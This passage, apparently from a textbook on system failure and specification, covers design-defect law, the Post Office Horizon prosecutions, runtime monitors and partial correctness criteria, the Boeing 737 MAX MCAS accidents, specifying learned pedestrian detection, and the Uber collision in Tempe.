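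Contract terms mainly protect the buyer, but a runaway wheelchair can also hit a stranger. American courts have developed two tests for defective design that do not depend on a contract. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. An ordinary rider expects a wheelchair to stay still when nobody is touching the joystick, so a chair that moves on its own fails the test. A jury can reach that conclusion without technical knowledge.

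Under the *risk-utility test*, the court weighs the danger of the design against its benefits. The California Supreme Court, which accepted both tests in *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), listed the relevant considerations: how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had. If better shielding for the wheelchair cost £30 per chair, shielding 10,000 chairs would cost £300,000. If the shielding prevented two injuries among those chairs, each doing £400,000 worth of harm, it would save £800,000, and the unshielded design would be defective. If only one chair in 50,000 would ever injure anyone, the expected saving would fall to £80,000, and the unshielded design would pass. Courts seldom calculate this so explicitly, and many people would object to pricing injuries at all, but the example shows how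 a chair can pass this test and still fail the consumer-expectation test.

The choice of test can therefore decide a case. In *Soule v General Motors* (1994), the California court limited the consumer-expectation test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and left complicated technical questions to the risk-utility test. An influential American restatement of the law in 1998 went further and generally required the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 instead calls a product defective if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". For safety purposes, the word "entitled" improves on Chillarege's definition of failure because customers who expect too much or too little do not set the standard, but the judge must then decide what people are entitled to expect.

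All these tests work because the court compares one product with one purpose, one expectation or one safer alternative. If the court rules that the wheelchair should have tolerated telephone networks, the next designer learns one new requirement, but not what else a wheelchair should tolerate.

### The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

The Horizon case concerned an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for the branches of the British Post Office. If Horizon calculated that a branch should hold more money than it did, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster, who ran the branch, responsible for the shortfall. Everyone agreed that the accounts should match the real transactions, but they disputed whether the accounts did, and the judges found the evidence hard to assess.

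From 1999 the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters and employees for theft and fraud based on Horizon's figures. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* puts the number of incorrect prosecutions at over 900. According to Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?*, courts presumed the output was reliable unless the defence could produce evidence against it, and this presumption was the issue at the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmistress whom a jury convicted of theft in 2010. Defendants had almost no way to produce such evidence because the bugs were not visible from a branch. Lee Castleton went bankrupt after challenging the Post Office in a civil court.

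In Randell's terms, the Post Office was part of Horizon's environment and also the first to judge whether the system had failed. It used Horizon, investigated the shortfalls and brought the prosecutions. The criminal courts were supposed to check the Post Office's judgment, but they had no more independent evidence than it did, because they relied largely on Horizon's own records and on evidence from the company that had built it.

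Even if Horizon had been reliable in general, that would not have justified the convictions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12,000 branches produce accounts each month, that a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 2,000, and that theft creates a real one equally often. The software is free of false shortfalls in 99.95% of accounts, but each month there will be about six shortfalls from bugs and six from theft, so the chance that any given shortfall is due to theft is only about half. A court needed to ask what the real numbers were.

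After 555 subpostmasters sued, the High Court decided the technical questions in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The judgment's appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the defects and the years in which they occurred. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that the court found Horizon "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010, "slightly more robust" from 2010 to 2015 and "more robust" from 2017. A *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), written while the judgment was still in draft, identified one positive point for the Post Office, about the current version of the system, and said it had otherwise lost "on virtually every point".

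Unlike the earlier courts, this one had experts instructed by both sides, who agreed on some of the answers before the trial began, and the judge could examine defects across many branches and years. A bug that looks like a clerk's excuse in a single trial is much easier to recognise when it appears in several branches. However, the judgment did not establish what had caused every shortfall, and it could not overturn a criminal conviction.

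Southwark Crown Court quashed the first six Horizon convictions in December 2020. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed another 39, including Misra's, and dismissed three appeals because it found that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute without examining each case. Ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people, which they thought better than leaving innocent people to wait for individual appeals.

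Judges still disagree about Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* reports that the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent two convictions based on Capture to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that legislation should overturn such convictions. By May the Post Office was opposing the appeals, arguing that it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture and that there seemed to be other evidence. The Horizon Compensation Advisory Board replied in June that the Post Office had a "blatant" conflict of interest. A similar argument to the Post Office's succeeded against three of the appellants in 2021, so it should be tested against the evidence in each case, but the board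 is right that the Post Office is badly placed to do this.

### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party who wanted to use a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that the section served no useful purpose and recommended relying on an older presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) notes that the Commission meant "mechanical instruments" to include computers. Parliament repealed section 69, and the presumption has applied in criminal cases since 2000.

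In principle, the presumption is easy to rebut. According to the Expert Witness Institute's summary of the government's account, a defendant need only show that the software may not have been working correctly, and the party relying on the record must then prove that it was. The barrister Stephen Mason argues that in practice the repeal reversed the burden of proof. His *Evidence from computers* says the Law Commission supposed that this would not be too onerous for defendants. The burden may be manageable when the evidence comes from a speed camera, which an independent expert can test, but it was too onerous in the Horizon cases because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records.

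Commentators differ on how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Computer Weekly's article says the Post Office relied on it. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) says that apparently nobody invoked it in the Horizon cases, but that it affected them anyway. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the presumption applies even when nobody invokes it. If the defence offers no evidence of a malfunction, the prosecution never has to prove that the computer worked.

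A court needs a default assumption about whether computer evidence is reliable, since it cannot hold a separate hearing on every text message. According to National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, the government was cautious because making prosecutors prove that every device worked could delay cases. It also said that any reform might have to distinguish messages and social media posts from evidence that software itself generates. That distinction is sensible, but a court should also consider who holds the fault records, because a default in favour of the computer does most harm when the party who benefits from it also controls the evidence that could rebut it.

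Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated, partly because police and courts now use software whose outputs are probabilities. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* cites revelations that the courts service had covered up a bug in its own computer systems that caused evidence to disappear or seem lost.

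The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on changing the presumption until 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the Ministry's page still listed it as a closed call for evidence and showed no government response. The presumption remains in force, so a defendant who suspects the software still has to find the first evidence against it.

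## Recognising failure during operation with partial criteria

Pilots and detector circuits have to detect failures while the system is running, whereas a court can wait for evidence before deciding that a system has failed. Many failures can be detected without a complete description of correct behaviour, because it is often easier to tell that something is wrong than to say what would be right in every case. A *partial criterion* is a rule that detects some failures without completely defining correct behaviour.

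### Recognising a wrong answer

Software testers face the same problem when they check a program's output. They call any means of deciding whether an output is correct a *test oracle*. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no practical oracle, sometimes because people wrote the program to find an answer they did not already know. Researchers now call this the test oracle problem. Weyuker also noted that a tester can sometimes be sure an output is wrong without knowing the right one. For example, a dispatcher who cannot work out how much fuel a flight needs can still reject an answer of minus 300 litres.

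The reason is logical. Suppose an output is correct only if it meets n conditions:

correct ⇔ P₁ ∧ P₂ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ

The output is wrong if any condition is false, so someone who knows only P₁ can sometimes prove a failure. To prove that the output is right, they would have to know and check every condition.

Ortmeier and Reif (2004), in *Failure-Sensitive Specification*, describe a push-button switch. The switch starts on or off, somebody presses it or doesn't, and its output then indicates on, off, both or neither, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 cases. A press should change the switch's state, and otherwise the state should stay the same, so the switch behaves correctly in four cases. One of their rules requires only that the output indicate exactly one of on or off. The rule doesn't specify which state is right, but it detects 8 of the 12 faulty cases. It misses the four in which the switch gives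 a clear but wrong indication.

Eight out of twelve is a share of the possible cases, not of the failures that will happen. If real switches mostly fail by sticking in one position, the rule will miss most failures.

### Safety and liveness

A *runtime monitor* is a device or program that checks a system's behaviour against a rule while the system runs. Some rules cannot be checked this way. The distinction between safety properties (nothing bad happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens) explains why.

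Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined safety and liveness properties precisely in 1985. If a course of events violates a safety property, it does so by some particular moment, and nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property has no such moment, because later events could still satisfy it whatever has happened so far. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a course of events is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

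For the hot-water tank, "the heater never runs while the tank is empty" is a safety property. Heating an empty tank for even a second violates it permanently. "The water eventually reaches 60 °C" is a liveness property. Water that is still cold after a week might yet warm up. A monitor has data only about the past, so it can never establish that a system has violated a liveness property.

Engineers deal with this by setting a deadline. "The water reaches 60 °C within an hour" is a safety property, because a violation is final once the hour is over. The pilots at Warsaw relied on such a deadline, probably without thinking of it as one, when they expected the aircraft to slow down within seconds. But somebody has to choose the deadline. One that is too short causes alarms whenever the incoming water is unusually cold, and one that is too long delays the discovery of a broken heater.

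A "safety" property, in the technical sense, need not involve danger. A rule that a lamp must never flash twice in a second is a safety property even if nobody minds when it does. A safety property also need not be a partial criterion. "The program returns the greatest common divisor within a millisecond" is a safety property that defines the right answer completely. However, partial criteria for use during operation are nearly always safety properties, because a monitor can detect when a system violates one. If the criteria contain only prohibitions and no deadlines, a system can satisfy all of them by doing nothing, like the inert software in the parked airliner.

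### Five partial criteria

The most general criterion is a list of losses that people refuse to accept, like the one that Leveson's STPA starts with. It might include deaths, injuries or the destruction of an aircraft. Anyone can recognise a crash as a failure without knowing how a stabiliser works. But a monitor has to detect an earlier sign, such as an aircraft descending too fast near the ground, while the crash can still be prevented. Earlier signs leave more time to act, but they depend on more assumptions about what leads to a loss, which makes the alarm less certain. The list may also be incomplete. People writing one for an accounting system would think of lost money, but they might not think of a clerk being wrongly convicted.

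Engineers can instead set limits on physical quantities. The hot-water controller had no protection against an empty tank. Suppose a heat-sensitive switch on the heating element cuts the current at 130 °C. Water keeps a submerged element cooler than that, so the switch will trip if the tank is empty, even if its designer considered only software errors that leave the heater on. A physical limit can therefore catch a failure whose cause nobody listed. It misses any failure that stays within the limit, such as a thermometer that sticks at 62 °C and leaves the water cold. A limit can also be wrong, like the one that led a program to reject genuine measurements of the ozone hole.

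A third approach compares two or more channels that should agree. If two sensors measure the same angle and differ by 20 degrees, at least one must be wrong, though the comparison does not show which. With three sensors, a computer can reject the one that disagrees with the other two, but this works only if most of them are right. In 2014, on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 that had left Bilbao, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze at similar values. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and pushed the nose down before the crew regained control.

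Software engineers hoped to get more independence by having separate teams write the same program. Weyuker had suggested using such a second program as a *pseudo-oracle*, since differing outputs would show that at least one program was wrong. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence decision, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. Six programs made no errors, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent errors would have produced, and eight failed together on two inputs.

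Some inputs were evidently difficult for many of the programmers. The experiment used students and a single small problem, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere. Comparison still has some use, since the programs did not share most of their errors. But the result shows that engineers cannot assume that two programs fail independently and multiply their failure rates. A more important limit here is that all 27 programs came from the same specification. If it had omitted a requirement, the programs could have all agreed and all been wrong.

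A fourth kind of criterion relates the outputs for different inputs. In 1998 T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced *metamorphic testing*, which uses such relations when nobody knows the individual answers. Few people know the sine of 1.234, but any correct program must satisfy

sin(x) = sin(π − x)

If a program's values for the two sides of the relation differ by more than a small rounding error, at least one value is wrong. A program that returns 0 for every input would still pass this test, so testers need several relations. During operation, a monitor can repeat a calculation with altered inputs, but not a physical event such as a landing.

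Just and Schweiggert (2011), in *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles*, measured how well partial oracles worked on an encoder for JPEG 2000, an image format. They used mutation analysis, in which researchers make many copies of a program, plant a small error in each, and score the oracle by the percentage of copies it rejects. This is one of the few ways to measure how much a partial criterion misses. However, the score applies only to the kinds of errors the researchers planted, usually small changes to the code, so it does not cover failures to meet a requirement that nobody thought of.

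Finally, engineers can compare a system with its own past. If a pump has drawn 5 amperes for two years and draws 7 today, an engineer has reason to inspect it even without knowing the ideal current. This criterion misses faults that have always been present, since they are part of the baseline. It can also miss slow changes. If the current rises by 1% a week and the monitor compares each week only with the one before, it will never record a rise of more than 1%, even though the current will rise by 68% in a year. The criterion also causes false alarms when a harmless change occurs, such as the installation of a larger pump.

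### How many alarms are real

Most of these criteria can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The share of alarms that are real depends on three rates. Let p be the proportion of flights on which the failure occurs, d the proportion of those failures that the monitor detects, and f the proportion of the other flights on which it gives a false alarm. Then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

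Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sensor fails on one flight in 100,000, that a monitor detects 99% of these failures, and that it gives a false alarm on one sound flight in 1,000. In a million flights, the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failed | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Sensor sound | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The monitor detects nearly every failure, but just under 1% of its alarms are real (9.9 of about 1,010). Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change that. Reducing false alarms to one in 100,000 flights would raise the share of real alarms to about 50%. Engineers can often reduce false alarms by tolerating larger differences between sensors, but then the monitor misses smaller errors.

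They can also require two different monitors to agree before an alarm sounds. If both have the rates above and err independently, false alarms fall to about one in a million flights, the pair still detects 98% of failures, and about 91% of alarms are real. But if one in ten of a monitor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the other, such as turbulence, false alarms rise to about 100 in a million flights and only 9% of alarms are real. Shared causes limit the benefit of a second monitor, just as they limit the benefit of a second channel in an engine controller.

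A low share of real alarms is acceptable if an unnecessary response does little harm. With the original numbers, it is worth responding to every alarm if an undetected failure does more than about 101 times as much harm as an unnecessary response. Automatically switching off a function that the aircraft can fly without might easily meet that condition. Responding to every alarm is harder to justify if a person has to do it, because a pilot who has learned that 99 alarms in 100 are false will sensibly check the instruments before acting, which takes time.

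### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, killing 157. On both aircraft, which were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, a false sensor reading caused a flight control function to push the nose down repeatedly. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines why Boeing had expected pilots to cope with this.

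The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. These tended to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing, was high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted if a pilot was flying manually, the flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

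MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. According to Indonesian findings that AirInsight reprints, a command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle of attack remained high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds after they released the switches. The designers assumed that pilots would use each five-second interval to return the aircraft to a balanced state.

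On the accident flights, MCAS responded to a high measured angle of attack as its designers had intended. The domain assumption that the measured angle was close to the real one was false. The safety of the design then depended on a second assumption, that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted command in time.

Boeing classified such a command in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". AirInsight's reprint explains that this rating spared Boeing two more rigorous analyses, which trace the effects of individual failures and the combinations of failures that could lead to a hazard. The NTSB reports that the rating relied on several assumptions about pilots:

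- They would readily recognise the problem from the movement of the trim wheel in the cockpit, the change in flight path or the heavier control column.
- They could keep the aircraft level with the column or the trim switches, without exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the column.
- If the movement was continuous, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric trim.

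Accounts of the Indonesian report differ slightly on the assumed timing. ThePrint gives one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) gives three seconds to deal with it correctly. The accounts may differ only in whether they count the first second.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor failure that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore experienced only a turning wheel, a heavier column and a falling nose. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed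 to tragedy* reports that Boeing also did not examine repeated false activations.

| | The runaway stabiliser that Boeing expected pilots to recognise | What the accident crews experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Continuous | About 10 seconds at first, then further movements after the pilots had trimmed against them |
| Other warnings | None in the simulator tests | Stick shaker, disagreeing airspeeds, disagreeing altitudes |
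| Trim wheel | Its movement would reveal the problem | It also turns during an ordinary climb, because another automatic function adjusts the stabiliser |
| Suggested procedure | Runaway stabiliser | Several, including the one for unreliable airspeed |

The Lion Air pilots recognised a problem almost at once, and the first officer reported disagreeing airspeeds about four seconds after take-off. But that warning did not identify the failure they were about to face. The flight manual and the crew's training did not mention MCAS, and according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had rejected an indicator light for it. The crew began the airspeed checklist and did not identify a runaway stabiliser. They countered more than 20 nose-down movements in about the last six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few.

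Another crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same false reading. After several nose-down movements, the captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. He switched off the electric trim, but when he switched it on again, the problem returned almost immediately. He then left it off for the rest of the flight, and the crew flew to Jakarta using the manual wheel. According to ThePrint, the crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds to recognise and stop the problem, 55 times the assumed four seconds. The captain had found the right response by experiment, without knowing that MCAS existed. The crew's report after landing mentioned neither the stick shaker nor the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn of his solution from it.

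By the time of the Ethiopian accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had issued instructions that described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them soon after the second nose-down movement. But recognising the failure was not enough, because the crew also had to recover from its effects. The stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, and the pilots had to keep pulling hard on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered brief electric trim inputs, consistent with the switches no longer being in the cutout position. MCAS acted again five seconds later.

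The investigators disagree about parts of this accident. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* gives the Ethiopian report's probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB agrees that the reading was false but concludes that a foreign object, most likely a bird, broke off part of the sensor. It also calls the report's criticism of missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent all operators information four months earlier.

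On three flights with the false reading, each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. In Boeing's defence, it used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, the assumptions agreed with FAA guidance, and the crew on the flight before the Lion Air accident did stop MCAS. But complying with the guidance is not evidence that the guidance was correct. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that aircraft show more clearly which action pilots should take first. FAA (2022) listed both the single sensor and the repeated commands as issues for Boeing to address.

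From the flight recorder data, we can roughly reconstruct what result each of the five criteria would have given for the left sensor's reading. The thresholds are illustrative, except for the 5.5 degrees, which comes from the revised software Boeing announced in 2019. That software compares the two sensors' readings and keeps MCAS inactive if they differ by at least that much while the flaps are retracted.

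| Criterion | Lion Air: left sensor about 20° above the right | Ethiopian Airlines: left sensor at up to 74.5°, 59.2° above the right |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable loss | Alarm only at impact | Alarm only at impact |
| Physical limit: no angle above 45° | Probably no alarm | Alarm |
| Redundant channels: less than 5.5° apart | Alarm | Alarm |
| Related inputs: same command if the two readings change places | Alarm | Alarm |
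| Past behaviour | Alarm against flights before mechanics replaced the sensor, none against the previous flight | Alarm, because the reading rose suddenly |

The fourth rule works because the aircraft has only one angle of attack, whichever sensor measures it, so something is wrong if swapping the two sensors' readings changes what MCAS does. This reconstruction shows that detecting the false reading did not require a complete description of how an airliner should fly. A computer could also have switched MCAS off without working out which sensor was right, whereas the crews had to work out which of several procedures applied. Because the reconstruction benefits from hindsight, it does not show that the designers should have chosen a particular rule.

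### Is a partial criterion just another specification?

One could object that these rules are themselves specifications. Whoever wrote "The sensors must agree to within 5.5 degrees" may have chosen the wrong number or forgotten something. If nobody can be sure that a specification is complete, nobody would seem able to be sure that a list of criteria is complete either.

Ortmeier and Reif's method starts with every possible combination of a component's signals and uses rules to exclude the faulty ones. The combinations that break a given rule make up one *failure mode*, or way of failing. For the switch, six rules reduce 32 combinations, including contradictory starting states, to the 4 correct ones. The same rules therefore provide both a specification and a list of failure modes, each complete relative to the chosen signals. A set of criteria that detected every failure would thus amount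 to a complete specification.

An omission matters less in a monitor than in a specification. The satisfaction argument, D, S ⊢ R, has to guarantee the requirement, and it can fail if one necessary premise is missing. A partial criterion only has to be right about the behaviour it rejects. If an engineer deletes five of the six rules for the switch, the remaining rule detects fewer failures, but every failure it detects is still real.

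A criterion can also be much easier to agree on than a specification. The pilots and the safety manager disagreed about when the reversers should be available, but they agreed that the reversers should not be available in the air. A monitor could enforce that rule while they still disagreed about the rest. One criterion can also cover causes that its author never considered, as the switch on the heating element illustrates. A specification of the controller's responses would have had to cover an empty tank explicitly.

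These advantages disappear if the criterion is wrong. Randell warns that measures to prevent faults from causing failures may themselves be fallible, as the error check on Ariane 5 was.

A criterion helps little if it relies on the same false assumption as the system it checks. At Warsaw, a monitor that used the shock-absorber signal to decide whether the aircraft had landed would have agreed with the braking controller throughout the nine-second delay. A different monitor could have raised an alarm when the radio altimeter showed the aircraft at runway height and the pilots had selected full reverse thrust for two seconds without getting it. That alarm would have sounded about three seconds before the lock released, but it would not have shown whether it was safe to open the reversers with only one leg firmly on the ground.

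## Learned functions for which no full specification exists

An aircraft's angle of attack has an exact definition, so a sensor reading is right or wrong even when the crew cannot tell which. A self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, and "pedestrian" has no such definition. Engineers usually give the car this ability through *machine learning*. They collect thousands of labelled images, called the *training set*, and an automatic procedure adjusts a program until its answers largely agree with the labels. Nobody writes rules for what makes something a pedestrian, so there is no full specification to check the finished program against.

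### Why "pedestrian" is hard to specify

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) asked how such a program could satisfy ISO 26262, the main international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. The standard assumes that engineers specify a component's safety requirements completely and check each stage of the design against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki doubt that the requirements for perception can be specified completely. A car has to use human categories because it moves among people, and there is evidence that rules capture such categories only partly, so examples are needed too.

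Two of their rules illustrate the difficulty. An object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing. An object is a pedestrian only if it is less than 8 feet tall. Together they give

standing, with all the listed parts ⇒ pedestrian ⇒ less than 8 feet tall

Neither rule settles how to classify a dustbin or a person in a wheelchair, and a complete specification would have to tell them apart. The rules also have exceptions, since a shop-window mannequin satisfies the first and a performer on stilts can break the second. An earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), used a limit of 9 feet in the same example, so even the simpler rule depends on judgement.

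Translating the rules into formal logic does not solve what Salay and Czarnecki call the *grounding problem*. The first rule defines a pedestrian by legs, arms and heads, but a camera supplies only pixels, and "leg" is as hard to define in terms of pixels as "pedestrian" is. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame, which a program can compare with an image, though such a model still learns partly from examples.

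Most people can see at a glance whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, but how they can tell is hard to put into words, like the sound of a failing pump. The requirement to recognize pedestrians is therefore tacit. The openness of the environment is a separate problem that would remain even if someone found the right words.

*Mind the gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "semantic gap" for cases in which the normal conditions for completely specifying a system's intended function are absent. It attributes the gap to unpredictable surroundings, the system's complexity and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. The transfer matters most for the pedestrian example. Human drivers have never needed a definition of a pedestrian, and engineers need one only because a machine is taking over the driver's judgement.

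### What takes the specification's place

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the view that perception cannot be fully specified except by defining a training set. Salay and Czarnecki reject this substitute because a specification applies to every possible input, including images nobody has taken yet, whereas a training set is finite and may not be representative. Good performance on the training set is also weak evidence, because training adjusts the program to perform well on it.

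They also mention that a program can learn incidental details of its examples, that dangerous situations are often rare in the data, and that the world can change after the data is collected. For example, if every bicycle in the training images has a rider, the program might do badly with a person pushing one, and its score on those images would not reflect this.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of ISO 26262 still works without a specification. Weighting each recommended method by how strongly the standard recommends it, they found that about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the program's inner workings, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do.

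They propose replacing the complete specification with two documents. One is the strongest partial specification that engineers can write, which might include rules of these kinds:

- *Limits*: no pedestrian is more than 8 feet tall.
- *Invariance*: the answer stays the same if everything in the image moves one pixel to the right.
- *Statistics*: the heights of pedestrians in a large batch of images follow a known distribution.
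- *Context*: a figure inside a shop window is not a pedestrian.

Engineers can use such rules to choose training data, guide training, check the trained program and monitor it on the road. Each rule still needs care. The second, for example, fails when a person at the right-hand edge of the image moves out of the frame.

The other document specifies the data. It requires examples from the whole range of inputs, with more of them where a mistake would be more dangerous. Engineers might demand examples of every combination of three levels of light, three postures, and whether the person is fully visible or partly hidden, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. This is again relative completeness, because all 18 could have plenty of examples without a single person pushing a bicycle, unless somebody had thought to list that.

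Some safety requirements don't depend on the difficult category. A car may only have to distinguish objects from empty space to avoid a collision, and Salay and Czarnecki think engineers may be able to specify that task completely. A conventional program could then keep the car from hitting anything, while the learned program made finer distinctions within the limits the conventional program set. They call this arrangement a *safety envelope*.

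### ISO 21448: harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. But a program that overlooks a pedestrian may be working exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448, which appeared in a preliminary version in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, covers this kind of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. Salay and Czarnecki, who wrote while it was still a draft, describe its scope as foreseeable misuse and the limits of sensors and algorithms.

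The standard distinguishes two kinds of weakness. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for, such as a rule that a car need only expect pedestrians at marked crossings. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit, such as a camera that cannot distinguish a dark coat from a dark road. Like a dormant fault in the dependability chain, either can remain harmless until some feature of the situation, called a *triggering condition*, activates it.

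The distinction is less clear for learned functions. If a program fails to detect people pushing bicycles, its developers may have asked for such people in the data and the program learned badly, or they may never have asked. If the whole specification is "recognise pedestrians", every mistake counts as a performance insufficiency, and none can be attributed to the specification because it contains so little. The two categories therefore help an investigator only if the developers specified their data in some detail.

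ISO 21448 also divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The 2019 version used "unsafe" for hazardous situations and "safe" for the rest. The examples here do not come from the standard.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person uses a marked crossing in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Heavy snow hides the road, and the developers know that the car cannot cope |
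| Unknown | A carnival float that nobody considered, which the car happens to avoid | A person in a carnival costume whom nobody considered, and whom the car ignores |

Developers can deal with a known hazard by improving the design or restricting where and when the car operates. For unknown hazards, the standard accepts indirect evidence, including long road tests, randomised inputs, simulations, searches for rare combinations of conditions, and experience from vehicles already in use. Developers set a target for the remaining risk in advance and use this evidence to argue that they have met it. They must also keep watching for new hazards after release. The evidence concerns how often surprises occur, so it can support a claim about risk without a list of them.

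The mathematics shows how much driving such a claim can need. If a harmful event has probability p on each trip, and n independent trips pass without one, the largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at that level of confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. The calculation assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same, so a major software update or a move to another city weakens the evidence.

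### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any marked crossing. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her first with radar and later with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

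| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
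| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected Herzberg when she was about 107 m away, and it never lost her completely. But whenever its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. Instead, it assigned her a typical goal for each category. For vehicles and bicycles in a lane, the goal was generally to travel along it. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

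The software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a marked crossing. The NTSB puts this strongly, writing that the design did not include "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to another part of its report, the software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed and direction if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

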